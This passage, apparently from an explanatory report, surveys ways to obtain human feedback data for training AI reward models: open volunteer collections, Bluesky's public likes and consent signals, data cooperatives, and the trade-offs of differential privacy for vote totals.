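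Platforms have not always cooperated. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In October it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such access too difficult. It is too early to judge how well the new right to internal data works.

### Open collections

Developers can avoid the platforms by asking people to contribute new reactions for everyone to use. The largest volunteer effort of this kind was OpenAssistant, which ended in 2023. More than 13,500 people wrote and judged over 160,000 messages in 35 languages, and the project released them under a licence that allows commercial use. Its main weakness was a narrow range of contributors. In a survey of them, about nine in ten respondents were men, and the median age was 26.

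*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is smaller but covers a wider range of people. The team paid 1,500 participants from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Each participant also completed a survey about their background and values, which researchers can link to that person's ratings using a code. A platform would have difficulty selling such linked records under European law, but the PRISM team could publish them because the participants had agreed to take part for that purpose.

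WildChat gave free use of a chatbot to people who consented to researchers publishing their conversations. This attracts more people than an appeal for volunteers, though someone has to pay for the chatbot.

In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues propose a more permanent system. They looked at why people keep contributing to open-source software and citizen science without pay, and concluded that contributors should get something useful in return. A group would use a model specialised for its needs, and its feedback would improve that model and go into a shared pool. For instance, speakers of a small language might correct a chatbot's grammar because they want a better chatbot in that language.

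Shachar Don-Yehiya and two colleagues also built ShareLM, a browser extension that lets people donate and rate their conversations with chatbots. Users can delete a conversation before it leaves their computer. That gives them more control than a privacy setting does, but persuading enough people to install the extension remains a problem.

Open collections also become dated as models change, which is why Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues want a continuing supply instead of another single release.

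#### Bluesky's likes

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already publishes its users' likes. Each like is a public record that shows who liked which post and when. Anyone can collect these records as they appear, without a licence or payment. If a user withdraws a like, Bluesky publishes the deletion too, but it cannot make others delete their copies.

This openness helps developers but has upset some users. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a collection of a million Bluesky posts for AI research. He removed it after many users complained. Most of them had known that strangers could read their posts, but that is different from having the posts included in a training set.

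In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a way for users to state what others may do with their public data. The proposal has separate choices for generative AI, bulk datasets, web archives, and connections to other social networks. Like a robots.txt file, these signals would work only if developers chose to respect them. They might still help in court, because a developer that had read a clear refusal would find it harder to argue that the user expected reuse.

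The signals would also leave it unclear whether developers could use a like when the person who liked a post allows AI training but the person who wrote it refuses, or vice versa. A cautious developer would use the like and the post only if both people allowed it. If half of users allowed training and their choices were independent, the developer could use only a quarter of the likes.

### Bargaining as a group

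Data cooperatives try to give users more bargaining power by pooling their data and letting members decide who can use it. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health records, choose which medical studies may use their data. This approach suits health research because a few thousand well-documented patients can be enough for a useful study, whereas a general reward model needs a much larger number of ordinary votes.

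The closest example involving votes is a group for Reddit users that Vana, which builds data-sharing tools, set up in 2024. About 140,000 people requested their data from Reddit, uploaded it and received a say in how the group used it. Reddit banned Vana's forum and accused the company of exploiting its data export tool, which Reddit said was meant for privacy requests.

Even a group of 140,000 people has limited bargaining power. Reddit earns at most about $1.50 a year per daily user from licences. At that rate, the group's data would be worth about $210,000 a year, less than half the price of a small contract with an annotation vendor. The group might charge more because it has records of who cast each vote.

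Collective licences suit creative work better than votes, likes and ratings. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, introduced a licence for training AI on its members' music. A developer needs such a licence because copyright protects the songs, but a society representing people who vote on or rate content would have no comparable right to license.

### Consent and usefulness

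AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the European order would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" and "without user knowledge or consent". His complaint is less persuasive because Google did not directly ask its users before using their clicks to improve its own products. Still, each extra copy of the data could be stolen or misused.

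Asking for consent avoids most of these problems but produces smaller datasets from less typical people. A regulator that wants many companies to have data on ordinary users will therefore have to share some of it without each person's consent and rely on anonymisation to protect those users.

A platform could release vote data only for posts with at least, say, 50 voters. That would remove small forums and most answers to specialist questions, so a model trained on the rest would learn mainly from popular posts.

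The platform could instead publish totals with random noise added. *Differential privacy*, the standard method, limits how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. The limit is a number called ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, including or leaving out one person's votes can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this, the platform adds noise to each total with an average size of

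most votes counted from any one person ÷ ε

In the earlier example, two replies received 40 and 25 upvotes during the same afternoon. The table shows how often noise at ε = 1 would put the wrong reply ahead.

| Most votes counted per person | Average noise in each total | Wrong reply ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 vote | Less than 0.001% |
| 10 | 10 votes | 20% |
| 100 | 100 votes | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 votes | 50% |

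Protecting a single vote has almost no effect on the comparison, but protecting the whole history of someone who has voted a thousand times makes it useless. A platform could count only ten votes from each person, which would also stop the most active voters from dominating. It would then have to discard most of its votes, so the totals of 40 and 25 would shrink and the real error rate would be higher than 20%.

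Noise does less damage to clear wins. A reply that leads by 212 to 9 would almost always stay ahead with a ten-vote limit. A reward model can also learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, provided the errors are random and there are enough pairs. Noise does the most damage to close comparisons, which can also be useful for training.

Facebook used both methods in 2020, when it gave approved researchers data on how people had viewed, shared and reacted to about 38 million web links. It included only links that people had publicly shared at least about 100 times, and it added noise to the totals. In 2021 a researcher in Italy noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report. Facebook had accidentally left out about half of its American users. Researchers had worked with the data for more than a year, but they could not check it against Facebook's log because they had only the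 altered totals.
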